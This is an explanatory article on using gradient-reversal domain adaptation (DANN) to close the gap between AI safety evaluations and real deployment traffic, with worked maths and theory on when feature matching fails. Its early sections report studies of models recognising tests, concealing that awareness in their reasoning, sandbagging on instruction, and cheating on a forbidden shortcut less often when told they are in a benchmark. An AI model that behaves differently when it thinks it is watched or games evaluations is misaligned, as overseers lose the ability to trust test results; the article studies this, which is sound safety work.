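# Gradient-reversal domain adaptation and the gap between safety evaluations and deployment

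## How do safety evaluation prompts differ from deployment traffic?

Domain adaptation is the branch of machine learning that deals with models trained on one kind of data and used on another. AI safety has a similar problem. Before a developer releases a large language model, testers score its responses to a curated set of prompts, many of them requests for something harmful. The scores then serve as evidence of how the model will behave after release, when it receives homework questions, broken code, half-finished emails, automated calls from other software and some real attempts at misuse. If the curated prompts differ enough from that traffic, the test results may not hold in deployment.

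Gradient reversal, a technique for training a network so that its internal representation of an input no longer gives away where the input came from, is one candidate for closing the gap. Whether it could help depends on what the gap consists of. OpenAI's 2026 paper *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* gives three reasons why test results may track deployment poorly: the tests cover too little, their prompts are unrepresentative, and models sometimes infer that they are in a test and behave differently. (The paper's own remedy is to replay real conversations with the new model.)

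### Terms

"Evaluation prompts" are curated inputs that testers use to measure a model's safety, before or after release. "Deployment traffic" means the inputs that real users and systems send to a released model. Some people call evaluation prompts "test-time prompts", which can be confusing because "test time" in machine learning often means the period of use after training.

In domain adaptation, a domain is a distribution over inputs and their correct labels. The source domain is the one whose labels we have. Here it is usually the evaluation prompts, since somebody has already decided that a request for bomb-making instructions counts as harmful. The target domain is the one we want results to carry over to, in this case deployment traffic, where a message about a skin rash arrives without a label. Researchers outside the big companies often lack even the unlabelled messages because,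 as OpenAI points out, labs usually cannot share private user conversations with them.

A neural network turns an input into lists of numbers, called features, layer by layer before it gives an output. For the prompt "how do I pick a lock?", the features in a middle layer might encode that the text is a question, is in English and concerns locks. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a language model's features to find out whether they encode a particular fact, such as whether a prompt is in English or French.

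The tested model is the language model whose safety is being evaluated. A safety classifier is a separate model that labels prompts or responses as harmful or harmless. It might flag "write a phishing email to my boss" but not "how do I recognise a phishing email?". When a safety classifier scores test results, it acts as a grader.

Two domains can differ in several ways. Write x for an input, y for its right label and P for probability.

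Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs P(x) changes, but the right label for a given input, P(y | x), stays the same. For example, an evaluation set may consist mostly of blunt requests for weapons instructions and deployment traffic mostly of requests for recipes, but "how do I build a pipe bomb?" is harmful in both.

Under label shift, the share of each label, P(y), changes; in the textbook version, the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same. Suppose half of the evaluation prompts are harmful but only one in a thousand deployment messages is. If a safety classifier catches 95% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, 95% of its flags on the evaluation set are right. With the same error rates in deployment, only about 2% of its flags are right, because harmless messages far outnumber harmful ones.

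Under conditional shift, the same input has different correct labels in the two domains. "List the ways into this building after hours" might count as harmful in a test about burglary and harmless when it comes from a security firm's own software. This is the most awkward kind of shift to deal with because unlabelled traffic can't reveal it, since the inputs can be identical in both domains. The gap between evaluation prompts and deployment traffic is presumably a mixture of all these kinds of shift, in unknown proportions.

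### How far apart the prompts are

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) measured the difference by comparing two widely cited public sets of harmful requests, AdvBench (520 prompts) and HarmBench (400), with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public dataset of chatbot conversations. It represented each text in two ways, with TF-IDF and with a neural sentence encoder. TF-IDF counts words and gives more weight to those that are rare across the texts, so it picks up shared vocabulary. The encoder turns each text into a vector that reflects its meaning.

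The two representations agree closely. Prompts within the benchmarks had a similarity to one another of 0.18 by TF-IDF and 0.19 by the encoder. Their similarity to traffic was 0.057 and 0.055, lower by a factor of 3.1 to 3.5. That gap may partly reflect the variety of ordinary traffic, since a varied collection has low similarity to everything, including itself. Kaur does not report the similarity of user queries to one another, which would be the natural baseline.

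Kaur also computed two measures of the distance between whole distributions, the sliced Wasserstein distance and the maximum mean discrepancy. These confirm that benchmarks and traffic are separate, but AdvBench and HarmBench are about as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022) as they are from the traffic (0.014 to 0.020). Evaluation prompts may therefore not be a single domain, and a method that carries results from AdvBench to the traffic would not automatically do the same for HarmBench.

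Kaur's larger caveat is that LMSYS-Chat-1M samples only ordinary use, whereas a released model also receives deliberate attacks, some of them encoded, multilingual or framed as role-play. A benchmark of harmful requests could be far from ordinary use and close to real attacks, as its designers intend. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic that would let anyone check this, and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks. Much of the measured distance may be the distance between harmful and harmless requests, which a safety classifier has to preserve.

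Regardless of which of these metrics is used, if a model produces no harmful output on 520 independent prompts, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%. A model with a true failure rate of 0.57% would produce no failures in such a test only about one time in twenty. This bound is too low if the prompts are correlated, as they often are because benchmark authors write many variants of one template. In Kaur's example of clusters of 25 prompts with a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is about 29% of the nominal one.

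A test with no failures bounds the failure rate only for prompts drawn the way the test prompts were. By itself, it sets no upper bound on the failure rate in deployment traffic. Kaur imagines a model that fails on only one kind of input, which almost never appears in the test but makes up nearly all of the traffic. The model shows no failures in the test and then fails constantly in deployment. Ruling this out requires an assumption that links the two distributions, and domain adaptation methods differ mainly in the assumption they make.

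### Whether the tested model can tell the difference

A language model may detect the same differences between evaluation prompts and deployment traffic that Kaur's metrics measure. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that an input belongs to a test. Researchers measure it by examining the model's activations, asking the model directly, or checking whether its written reasoning mentions being tested.

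Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, probed the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They assembled pairs of texts that differ in whether they point to testing or to deployment. One pair asks the model whether it is being evaluated and supplies the answer "yes" in one copy and "no" in the other. The average difference between the activations on the two sides gives a direction in activation space. To score a new prompt, they projected the activations of all its tokens onto that direction and took the mean. They built one probe for each combination of six training sets and 80 layers, for a total of 480.

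The usual measure of success here is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test item scores higher than a randomly chosen deployment item. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The probe that Nguyen and colleagues chose scored 0.816. Prompt length alone scored 0.584, a count of special characters 0.598 and a random direction 0.517, so the probe was detecting more than crude surface cues. The 0.816 is probably slightly too high, because the team chose the best layer using the same data they used to report the score.

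They then ran the probe on four existing sets of deception tests. It classed 37% of the prompts as test-like in one set, which contains short descriptions of fairly realistic situations, and 81%, 94% and 100% in the others. The probe's classifications clearly depend partly on style. Test-like prompts tended to have more formatting and structure, and the probe also classed maths questions from the deployment data as test-like when they resembled benchmark problems.

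In another experiment, the team instructed the model to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. Pushing its activations along the probe directions recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy at every strength they tried, while adding a line to the prompt to suggest real deployment recovered 83%. This matters for any plan to remove the signal that distinguishes tests from deployment, because a direction from which a researcher can read that distinction may have little to do with how the model acts on it.

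Asking a model outright is cruder, but it works on models whose internals are closed to outsiders. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and followed each with closed questions such as whether the conversation was an evaluation. Because a question that works well on one model can fail on another, they selected up to five questions per model from a pool of 20. They scored each transcript by the share of answers that pointed to "evaluation". AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model in each commercial family scored highest. Their benchmark built on an earlier one by Needham and colleagues (2025), on which AUROC reached up to 0.83 overall and up to 0.95 on agentic transcripts, in which the model carries out a task with tools.

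These numbers have several weaknesses. The deployment transcripts are public and may not resemble any company's actual traffic. A question that mentions evaluation may itself suggest the idea, and the method assumes honest answers. Li and colleagues also found that the model that wrote the transcript accounted for 11.25% of the variance in scores on deployment transcripts, when it should have accounted for none. Every judge rated transcripts from Claude Opus 4.5 the most deployment-like, regardless of topic. Two collections of transcripts can therefore be easy to tell apart because of differences unrelated to testing, and any classifier that learns to separate them will use those differences too.

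Being able to answer when asked is also different from raising the question unprompted. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, describes a weakening of several properties that let overseers keep track of AI systems. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2, a current Anthropic model, considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Unlike an AUROC, this figure does not measure how well the model distinguishes tests from real use. The model might consider the question just as often in real use, in which case the habit would not separate the two domains.

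Written reasoning can also understate a model's awareness that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites AISI tests of the older Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Probes are hard to validate too. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, points out that validating any such proxy requires deployment data, which testers lack.

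### Whether awareness changes behaviour

A model could recognise every test and still behave the same way. In the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) uses the term "evaluation invariance" for the extent to which a model's behaviour stays the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. Using interpretability tools, Anthropic found internal signs of test awareness connected to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. According to cheema, Anthropic gives no estimate of how much this awareness changed those choices, or in which direction.

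Safety evaluations can make models look less safe than they are in deployment. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models at OpenAI on long tasks in which an agent runs into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and must decide how to respond. All six did worse in the safety evaluations than in comparable production situations. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose substantially raised or lowered its success rate, depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

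peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found the more familiar pattern. In a task that tempts the model to take a forbidden shortcut, one added line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%. Its predecessor barely moved, from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and the author calls it very tentative. It may not even conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's result, since a line that mentions a benchmark of agent behaviour goes some way towards naming the objective. Taken together, the two results make it hard to correct for evaluation awareness with a fixed discount, because the error can run either way.

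### What could carry over

"The evaluation generalises" can mean three things. The first is that a safety classifier trained on labelled evaluation prompts also labels deployment traffic correctly. Domain adaptation fits this meaning most directly, because it assumes a classifier, labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples.

It can also mean that the tested model behaves in deployment as it did in the test, responding to the same request in the same way whether or not the setting looks artificial. This is a property of the model, so a developer who wants it may have to change the model, for instance by training it to ignore test cues.

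It can also mean that the failure rate carries over. This rate is the share of inputs from a stated distribution on which the tested model misbehaves, and evaluators hope the rate on evaluation prompts indicates the rate on deployment traffic.

Success at one of these does not imply success at the others. A grader could be flawless in both domains while the tested model behaves well in tests and badly in use. A model that behaves consistently can also have different failure rates in the two domains. Suppose a model fails on 10% of role-play requests and 0.1% of plain ones, whether or not it is being tested. It fails about 5% of the time on an evaluation set that is half role-play, but only about 0.2% of the time, some 25 times less often, in traffic that is 1% role-play. Finally, a developer might estimate the deployment rate accurately from real conversations even if the model remains acutely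 sensitive to test cues. The estimate could be accurate even with a poor grader, provided that the grader's false alarms and misses happen to cancel out.

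## How does gradient reversal hide where an input came from?

A safety classifier trained on labelled evaluation prompts can learn patterns that do not hold in deployment traffic. Suppose the harmful prompts in its training set are all tidy, complete sentences because their authors wrote them as test items. The classifier may come to treat tidiness as a sign of harm and miss a misspelt request for the same thing from a real user. Gradient reversal changes the features the classifier uses. If tidiness reveals that an input came from the evaluation set, training removes it from the features, so the classifier can no longer rely on it.

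Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) introduced the technique for image recognition in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) extended it to text in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, where they called the network DANN. Their motivation was a theorem that bounds a classifier's error on the target domain partly by how easily another classifier can separate the two domains.

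### The network and its data

DANN has three parts. The feature extractor turns an input into features. The label predictor predicts the label from those features. The domain classifier uses the same features to estimate the probability that the input came from the target domain, which here is deployment traffic. After training, the domain classifier is no longer needed, and the other two parts form the safety classifier.

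The label predictor needs evaluation prompts with harm labels. The domain classifier needs inputs from both domains, but the only label it needs is each input's source, which the developer already knows. The feature extractor learns from both the label predictor and the domain classifier. In their image experiments, Ganin and Lempitsky filled half of each batch of 128 with labelled source images and the other half with unlabelled target images. A developer could do the same with evaluation prompts and user messages, and would need to collect the user messages but not label them for harm.

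### The objective and the reversal layer

Neural networks learn by reducing a loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. Backpropagation works backwards through the layers to compute the gradient, which measures how the loss changes when each parameter increases slightly. Gradient descent then moves every parameter a small step against its gradient.

DANN has a label loss L_y, averaged over source inputs only, and a domain loss L_d, averaged over inputs from each domain. The objective combines them:

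E = L_y − λ L_d

Here λ is a positive number that sets how much hiding the domain counts relative to predicting the label. Training adjusts the feature extractor and the label predictor to make E small. It adjusts the domain classifier to make E large, which, because of the minus sign, means making the domain loss small. Write θ_f, θ_y and θ_d for the parameters of the feature extractor, label predictor and domain classifier, and μ for the learning rate, which sets the step size. The updates are:

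θ_f ← θ_f − μ (∂L_y/∂θ_f − λ ∂L_d/∂θ_f)

θ_y ← θ_y − μ ∂L_y/∂θ_y

θ_d ← θ_d − μ ∂L_d/∂θ_d

These updates are ordinary gradient descent except for the minus sign in front of λ. With a plus sign, the feature extractor would learn to make the two domains' features more different, which would help the domain classifier tell them apart.

Standard software performs descent on a sum of losses, so Ganin and Lempitsky produced the minus sign by adding a layer between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. On the forward pass, when the network computes its predictions, this gradient reversal layer returns its input unchanged, so R(x) = x. On the backward pass, it multiplies the gradient by −λ, as if dR/dx = −λI, where I is the identity matrix. No mathematical function has both properties, since the derivative of R(x) = x is I, and Ganin and Lempitsky call the layer a "pseudo-function". It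 has no parameters to learn and is easy to program.

In the image experiments, λ rises during training. If p is the fraction of training completed, then

λ = 2 / (1 + exp(−10p)) − 1

which gives 0 at the start, 0.46 after a tenth of the training and 0.99 at the halfway point. The domain classifier's early signal is mostly noise, and a low λ keeps that noise out of the features. The domain classifier itself trains at full strength throughout. Ganin and Lempitsky did not tune this schedule, but researchers still use a similar one: *Discriminator-free adversarial domain adaptation for robust speech classification* (2026) describes the same kind of rise from 0 to 1.

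### One step by hand

In a simple example, a deployment prompt has a single feature, currently 0.5, and a domain classifier computes the probability that the prompt is from deployment as sigmoid(2 × feature). The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1. The classifier therefore assigns the correct answer, deployment, a probability of sigmoid(1) = 0.73.

The domain loss is minus the logarithm of that probability, or 0.31. Its gradient with respect to the feature is (0.73 − 1) × 2 = −0.54. Because the gradient is negative, raising the feature would lower the loss and make the domain easier to identify. Ordinary descent with a step of 0.1 would raise the feature to 0.554. With λ = 0.5, the reversal layer turns −0.54 into +0.27, and the same step lowers the feature to 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.27 = 0.473. The domain classifier's output falls from 0.731 to 0.720.

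An evaluation prompt with a feature of −0.5 moves the other way, to −0.473, so the two prompts come closer together. The domain classifier also learns, but without the reversal. The gradient on its weight is (0.73 − 1) × 0.5 = −0.13, which raises the weight from 2 to 2.013 and brings its output for the deployment prompt back up to 0.722. If training goes well, the features of the two domains overlap so thoroughly that no weight can separate them, and the output settles around 0.5.

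In a real network, the reversed gradient changes the feature extractor's parameters rather than the feature itself, and the new parameters then give the prompt a lower feature value. On an evaluation prompt, the label loss also produces a gradient, which may point the opposite way. For example, if harmful requests are common in the evaluation set but rare in traffic, harmfulness helps to identify the domain, so reversal weakens the feature that the label predictor needs.

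### The original experiments

Ganin and colleagues first tested DANN on a toy problem. The source data were 300 labelled points in two interlocking crescents, one for each label. The target data were another sample of the same shape, rotated by 35 degrees and without labels. An ordinary network misclassified some of the rotated points, while DANN classified all the points in both domains correctly.

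The next experiments used images. MNIST is a dataset of handwritten digits, MNIST-M shows the same digits blended into patches of colour photographs, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. The synthetic datasets contain computer-generated images of numbers and traffic signs. The table gives accuracy on the target domain and includes a network trained on target labels as an upper bound.

| Source and target | No adaptation | DANN | Trained on target labels |
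|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to MNIST-M | 52.3% | 76.7% | 96.0% |
| Synthetic numbers to SVHN | 86.7% | 91.1% | 92.2% |
| SVHN to MNIST | 54.9% | 73.9% | 99.4% |
| Synthetic signs to real signs | 79.0% | 88.7% | 99.8% |

DANN closed between two fifths and four fifths of the gap to the ceiling. The exact size of the gains is somewhat uncertain, since the one from SVHN to MNIST was 19 points here but only 12 in the 2014 paper.

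The method failed in the opposite direction, from MNIST to SVHN. A network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits got about 25% of SVHN's house numbers right, and DANN did not improve on that. Ganin and colleagues attribute the failure to SVHN's greater diversity. A network trained on SVHN already gives fairly similar features to both kinds of image, whereas one trained on MNIST gives them very different features. *Towards All-around Knowledge Transferring* (2020) reports the same difficulty and finds that DANN could lower accuracy.

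Later progress on this task came from adding constraints. In *A DIRT-T Approach to Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018) argue that matching the two feature distributions is a weak requirement when the feature extractor is very flexible. For instance, photographed 3s could land where the handwritten 8s are, and the domain classifier still couldn't tell the two domains apart. Shu and colleagues penalized boundaries between labels that pass through dense clusters of data, and beat the previous best method on MNIST to SVHN by over 20%.

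Adapting a safety classifier from benchmarks to real traffic looks more like the direction that failed. Kaur found that benchmark prompts resemble one another far more than they resemble real traffic, so the source is probably less varied than the target. The analogy is loose, though, because a safety classifier built on a pretrained language model starts with much more general features than a small network that has seen only handwritten digits.

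The experiment on Amazon reviews is closer to safety classification, and its results are much less impressive. The task was to predict whether a review gave a product at least four stars. The reviews covered four kinds of product, which made 12 pairs of source and target. For each pair, DANN was trained on 2,000 labelled reviews from the source and 2,000 unlabelled reviews from the target. It beat an otherwise identical network on nine pairs, tied on one and lost on two. Its average accuracy was 76.3%, compared with 76.1% for the other network. By Ganin and colleagues' significance test, there was an 87% probability that DANN was the better method, but a gain of 0.2 points hardly matters in practice.

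They repeated the experiment using features from mSDA, an existing method that learns from unlabelled text in both domains by reconstructing reviews from corrupted copies. The ordinary network's average rose to 80.3% and DANN's to 81.3%. Most of the improvement over the raw data therefore came from mSDA, and gradient reversal added about one point.

Ganin and colleagues also measured how separable the domains were, using the proxy A-distance. It equals 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is the error rate of a newly trained domain classifier, so it is 0 when the classifier does no better than chance and 2 when it makes no mistakes. DANN lowered this distance, as intended, but mSDA raised it above its raw-data level and still improved accuracy. Evidently, features can become more useful in a new domain even as they make it easier to tell where an input came from.

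### Why training can be unstable

Ordinary training reduces a single loss. DANN training has to find a saddle point, where no small change to the feature extractor or label predictor lowers E and no small change to the domain classifier raises it. Gradient steps may circle that point without ever reaching it.

In a simple game with two numbers, gradient steps spiral away from the saddle point. Let E = x × y, where x moves to lower E and y moves to raise it, so the saddle point is (0, 0). Starting from (1, 0) with a learning rate of 0.1, the pair moves to (1, 0.1), then (0.99, 0.2), and continues around the origin. Each step takes it about 0.5% further from the origin, so after 100 steps it is 1.6 times as far away as when it started.

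In *Domain Adversarial Training*, Acuna, Law and colleagues (2022) analysed DANN as a game between its three parts. Near a well-behaved equilibrium, infinitely small steps would converge, but steps of a realistic size may not. Let a be the strength of the pull towards the equilibrium and b the speed of rotation around it. When b is larger than a, the learning rate must stay below 2a / (b² − a²). With a = 1, the limit is about 0.02 for b = 10 and about 0.0002 for b = 100. They proposed averaging the gradient at the current point with the gradient one step ahead. On VisDA-2017, a benchmark for adapting from synthetic images to real ones, this raised DANN's accuracy from 71.7% to 73.8%, and training took less than twice as long.

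A domain classifier that is too accurate causes a different problem. If the worked example used sigmoid(20 × feature) instead of sigmoid(2 × feature), the probability of the right answer would be 0.99995, and the gradient on the feature would shrink from −0.54 to −0.0009. Reversing such a small gradient changes the features almost not at all, even though this is when they most need to change. According to *Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation* (Tzeng, Saenko and colleagues, 2017), this can happen early in training because the domain classifier converges quickly. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), a paper on defending language models against attacks such as jailbreaks, suggests the same problem as a reason gradient reversal worked less well there than training the classifier and the main network in alternating phases.

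Training the features on swapped domain labels can avoid the vanishing gradient. If the domain classifier is almost certain that a prompt comes from deployment, the label "evaluation" produces a large loss and a large gradient. Tzeng and colleagues warn that this leads to oscillation when the features of both domains are changing, since the domain classifier can respond by flipping its answers. They therefore keep the source features fixed and train only the target features. Ganin and Lempitsky had also tried swapped labels but saw no significant improvement.

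Shen, Qu and colleagues (2017), in *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation*, replaced the domain classifier with a network that estimates the Wasserstein distance, roughly the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. This distance still provides a useful gradient when the two distributions do not overlap. Weakening the domain classifier would be a poor alternative, because it could then fail to identify the domain even when the features still encode it.

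### Choosing λ without target labels

The method is designed for target domains without labels, so a developer can't settle these choices by comparing accuracy on the target domain across settings. Ganin and Lempitsky suggest watching the error on source test data and the domain classifier's error, both of which can be measured without target labels. Adaptation tended to succeed when the source error was low and the domain classifier's error was high.

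Ganin and colleagues chose DANN's settings for the Amazon reviews by reverse validation. For each combination of settings, they trained DANN from source to target and used it to label the target reviews. They then trained a second DANN from target to source, using those labels, and checked its predictions against the true source labels. They kept the combination with the lowest error.

Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2022) tested how well label-free selection works in *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*. They trained ten adaptation algorithms, including DANN, on 31 image tasks with 100 random settings each, and saved a million network snapshots. They left out reverse validation because it scores whole training runs rather than snapshots. The best rule for DANN was to pick the snapshot with the highest accuracy on held-out source data.

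On MNIST to MNIST-M, DANN reached 92.2% accuracy when target labels were used to select the network. With the source-accuracy rule it reached 57.6%, the same as the network without adaptation. The average loss on the larger benchmarks was 5.4 points. On all 12 tasks in one of those benchmarks, DomainNet126, the rule gave the same accuracy as the unadapted network, presumably because adaptation slightly lowers accuracy on the source. Musgrave and colleagues point out that most papers in the field select their networks with target labels, so published gains measure what a method can achieve with information its users are supposed to lack. Acuna and colleagues also used target labels to tune their digit experiments.

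*Tune it the Right Way* (2021) concedes that a small set of target labels may be reasonable for methods that are hard to tune without labels. But if one message in a thousand is harmful, a random sample of 500 will contain no harmful messages about 60% of the time. For a safety classifier, such a sample would give a good estimate of how often it flags harmless messages but almost no information about how many harmful ones it misses. To measure the misses, the developer would have to search the traffic for harmful messages, and a search that relies on the existing classifier will mostly find the kinds it already catches.

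## When do matching features guarantee accuracy on the target domain?

Without labelled deployment traffic, a developer can't directly check whether an adapted safety classifier works on that traffic. A theorem could help by bounding the classifier's error there in terms of quantities the developer can measure. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) proves the theorem usually cited in support of DANN, but one term in its bound depends on the missing labels, and gradient reversal can make that term larger.

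### The bound

Take any set of classifiers, such as all linear classifiers that read a given list of features. Apart from a correction for the limited number of samples, every classifier h in the set satisfies

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + D + J

Here ε_S(h) is the source error, the share of evaluation prompts that h labels wrongly, and ε_T(h) is the target error, the share of deployment prompts that h labels wrongly.

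The domain distance, D, is based on how often two classifiers from the set disagree with each other in each domain. A pair that disagrees on 2% of evaluation prompts and 12% of traffic has a gap of 10 percentage points. D is the largest gap for any pair in the set.

J is the joint error, the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in the set achieves. It is usually written λ or λ*, but here λ is the strength of the gradient reversal. If J is large, no single classifier in the set is accurate in both domains, so training on evaluation prompts is unlikely to produce one that is accurate on deployment traffic.

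To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves the joint error J. On traffic, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate is at most D higher on traffic than on evaluation prompts, where they can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. So the error of h on traffic is at most its source error, plus D, plus the errors of h* on the two domains, which sum to J. With a source error of 3%, a domain distance of 10% and a joint error of 2%, h mislabels at most 15% of traffic.

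A developer can measure the source error on held-out evaluation prompts. Estimating the domain distance requires only unlabelled inputs. Ben-David and colleagues estimate it from a domain classifier's error rate, which gives the proxy A-distance. A guarantee needs an upper estimate of the distance, but this method gives a lower one because training may miss a better domain classifier. Finding the best classifier is computationally intractable, even among linear classifiers.

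The joint error, J, is harder to estimate because doing so takes labelled target data. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough labelled target data would not need to adapt a source classifier. In their experiments on Amazon reviews, they treated J as negligible because they assumed that words of praise and complaint mean much the same for any product. Even then, the numbers were not usable as guarantees. When they adapted from book or DVD reviews to clothing reviews, the estimated distance alone was well above one half, the error rate of a coin flip.

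### How matching can raise the joint error

DANN's label loss lowers the source error, and its reversed gradient is meant to lower the domain distance, but nothing in the objective lowers the joint error, J. *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, gave an earlier version of the bound that applied to a fixed set of features and explicitly assumed that J was small. In DANN, the features change during training, and J changes with them.

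Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) showed in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* that fixing a feature extractor can raise J, the lowest joint error, but never lower it. A classifier applied to features can use only the information they retain, so fixing the extractor leaves fewer classifiers to choose from. This also leaves fewer pairs of classifiers to compare, so D, the largest gap in disagreement, can only shrink or stay the same. DANN may therefore increase J as it reduces D.

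In an extreme case from the earlier paper, the task was to label words by part of speech, with financial news as the source and biomedical abstracts as the target. With the raw features, the proxy A-distance was 1.80 out of a possible 2, and the error on the target was 25%. Projecting the features onto 200 random directions cut the distance to 0.22 but raised the error to 56%, because the projection also scrambled the information about grammar. An existing method that looks for words with similar roles in both domains reached a distance of 0.21 and an error of 22%.

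A developer would have noticed the problem with random projections, because the training loss on the source also rose. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the failure has no visible sign.

In their example, each input is a single number. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, written U(−1,0), and the right label is 1 above −1/2 and 0 below it. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the right label is 1 below 3/2 and 0 above it. The rule "label 1 between −1/2 and 3/2, and 0 elsewhere" makes no mistakes in either domain, so the joint error is 0.

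Suppose the feature extractor adds 1 to every negative input and subtracts 1 from every positive one. Both domains then fill the interval from 0 to 1 evenly, and no domain classifier can beat chance. But a feature of 0.8 comes from −0.2 in the source, where the right label is 1, and from 1.8 in the target, where it is 0. The labels conflict in this way across the whole interval, so source error and target error sum to 1 for every classifier, and a classifier with no source error gets every target input wrong. The joint error has risen from 0 to 1, so the bound still holds but guarantees only that the target error is at most 100%.

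A feature extractor that still adds 1 to source inputs but maps each target input x to 2 − x would have worked. Source and target features again fill the interval evenly, but now the correct label is 1 for features above 1/2 in both domains. The two extractors do equally well on DANN's objective, and a developer with no target labels cannot tell which one training has found.

Johansson and colleagues give a similar example, restated here for safety data. Suppose half of the inputs in each domain are harmful. In the evaluation set, every harmful prompt is tidy and every harmless one is messy. In traffic, every harmful prompt is messy and every harmless one is tidy. Half of the inputs are tidy in both domains, so neither tidiness nor harmfulness alone can distinguish the domains. A feature extractor that keeps only tidiness therefore matches the domains perfectly and allows zero source error,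 just like one that keeps only harmfulness. But the classifier built on tidiness mislabels all of the traffic. Gradient reversal can remove a misleading cue that is more common in one domain, but its objective does not penalize a cue that is equally common in both and differs only in how it relates to the label.

Zhao and colleagues also proved an upper bound that replaces J with a more intuitive quantity, the rate at which the source's and target's labeling rules give different labels, measured in whichever domain makes it smaller. Under covariate shift, the two rules agree about inputs, so the rate measured on inputs is zero. But DANN matches distributions of features, so under this bound a low source error and matching distributions are enough only if the rules also agree about features, and agreement about inputs does not ensure that.

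### Information lost on the way to the features

Suppose a feature records only that a prompt asks about doses of a medicine, so it doesn't distinguish worried parents' questions from requests for help poisoning somebody. Each prompt has the same correct label in both domains. But most evaluation prompts with this feature may be poisoning requests, while nearly all those in deployment come from parents. The best label for the feature is then "harmful" in evaluation and "harmless" in deployment, so covariate shift in the inputs has become conditional shift in the features.

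As Johansson and colleagues point out, a feature extractor is certain to avoid this only if it is invertible, meaning that the input can be recovered from the features. The extractor in Zhao's example is not invertible, since it maps both −0.2 and 1.8 to 0.8. But an invertible extractor cannot make the source cover parts of the target that the source did not already cover, and gaining that coverage is the main reason for learning new features.

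Johansson and colleagues therefore proved a bound with a separate term for lost information. It adds the source error, reweighted towards features common in the target; a penalty for target features that hardly occur in the source; and the extra target error from discarding information. A developer can estimate everything except the last term. Johansson and colleagues suggest keeping that term small by also training the features to allow a reconstruction of the input. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the term is smaller when the features are closer to invertible. For a safety classifier, such training would work against gradient reversal, because features that allow a good reconstruction of a prompt preserve its formatting and phrasing, the cues that reversal is supposed to remove.

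### When harmful requests are rarer in deployment

The failures described so far occur when features match in the wrong way. If the share of harmful inputs differs between domains, every exact match gives some harmful inputs in one domain the same features as harmless inputs in the other.

Suppose that 50% of evaluation prompts and 0.1% of deployment messages are harmful. If the features have exactly the same distribution in both domains, a classifier that uses only those features must flag the same share q of inputs in both. The source error is then at least the difference between q and 0.5, and the target error is at least the difference between q and 0.001, so the two errors sum to at least 0.499 for any q.

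A classifier that is perfect on the evaluation set has q = 0.5. Out of a million real messages, it flags about 500,000, of which at most 1,000 are harmful. The flagged half may not include all 1,000, because matching the overall distributions does not determine which messages get the features of harmful prompts. A classifier that flags only 0.1% of traffic also flags only 0.1% of the evaluation set, so it misses at least 99.8% of the harmful prompts there. If 20% of evaluation prompts were harmful, the errors would still sum to at least 0.199.

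Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*, proved the version of this result for a classifier with no source error: its target error is at least the difference between the two shares. Zhao and colleagues proved a more general lower bound that also covers features that match only partly:

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ (d_Y − d_Z)²

Here d_Y is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two domains' label distributions, and d_Z is the same distance between their feature distributions. This distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The bound applies when d_Y is at least as large as d_Z. The proof uses the fact that a classifier's predictions cannot differ more between domains than the features do. If the true labels differ more than the features, some predictions must be wrong in at least one domain.

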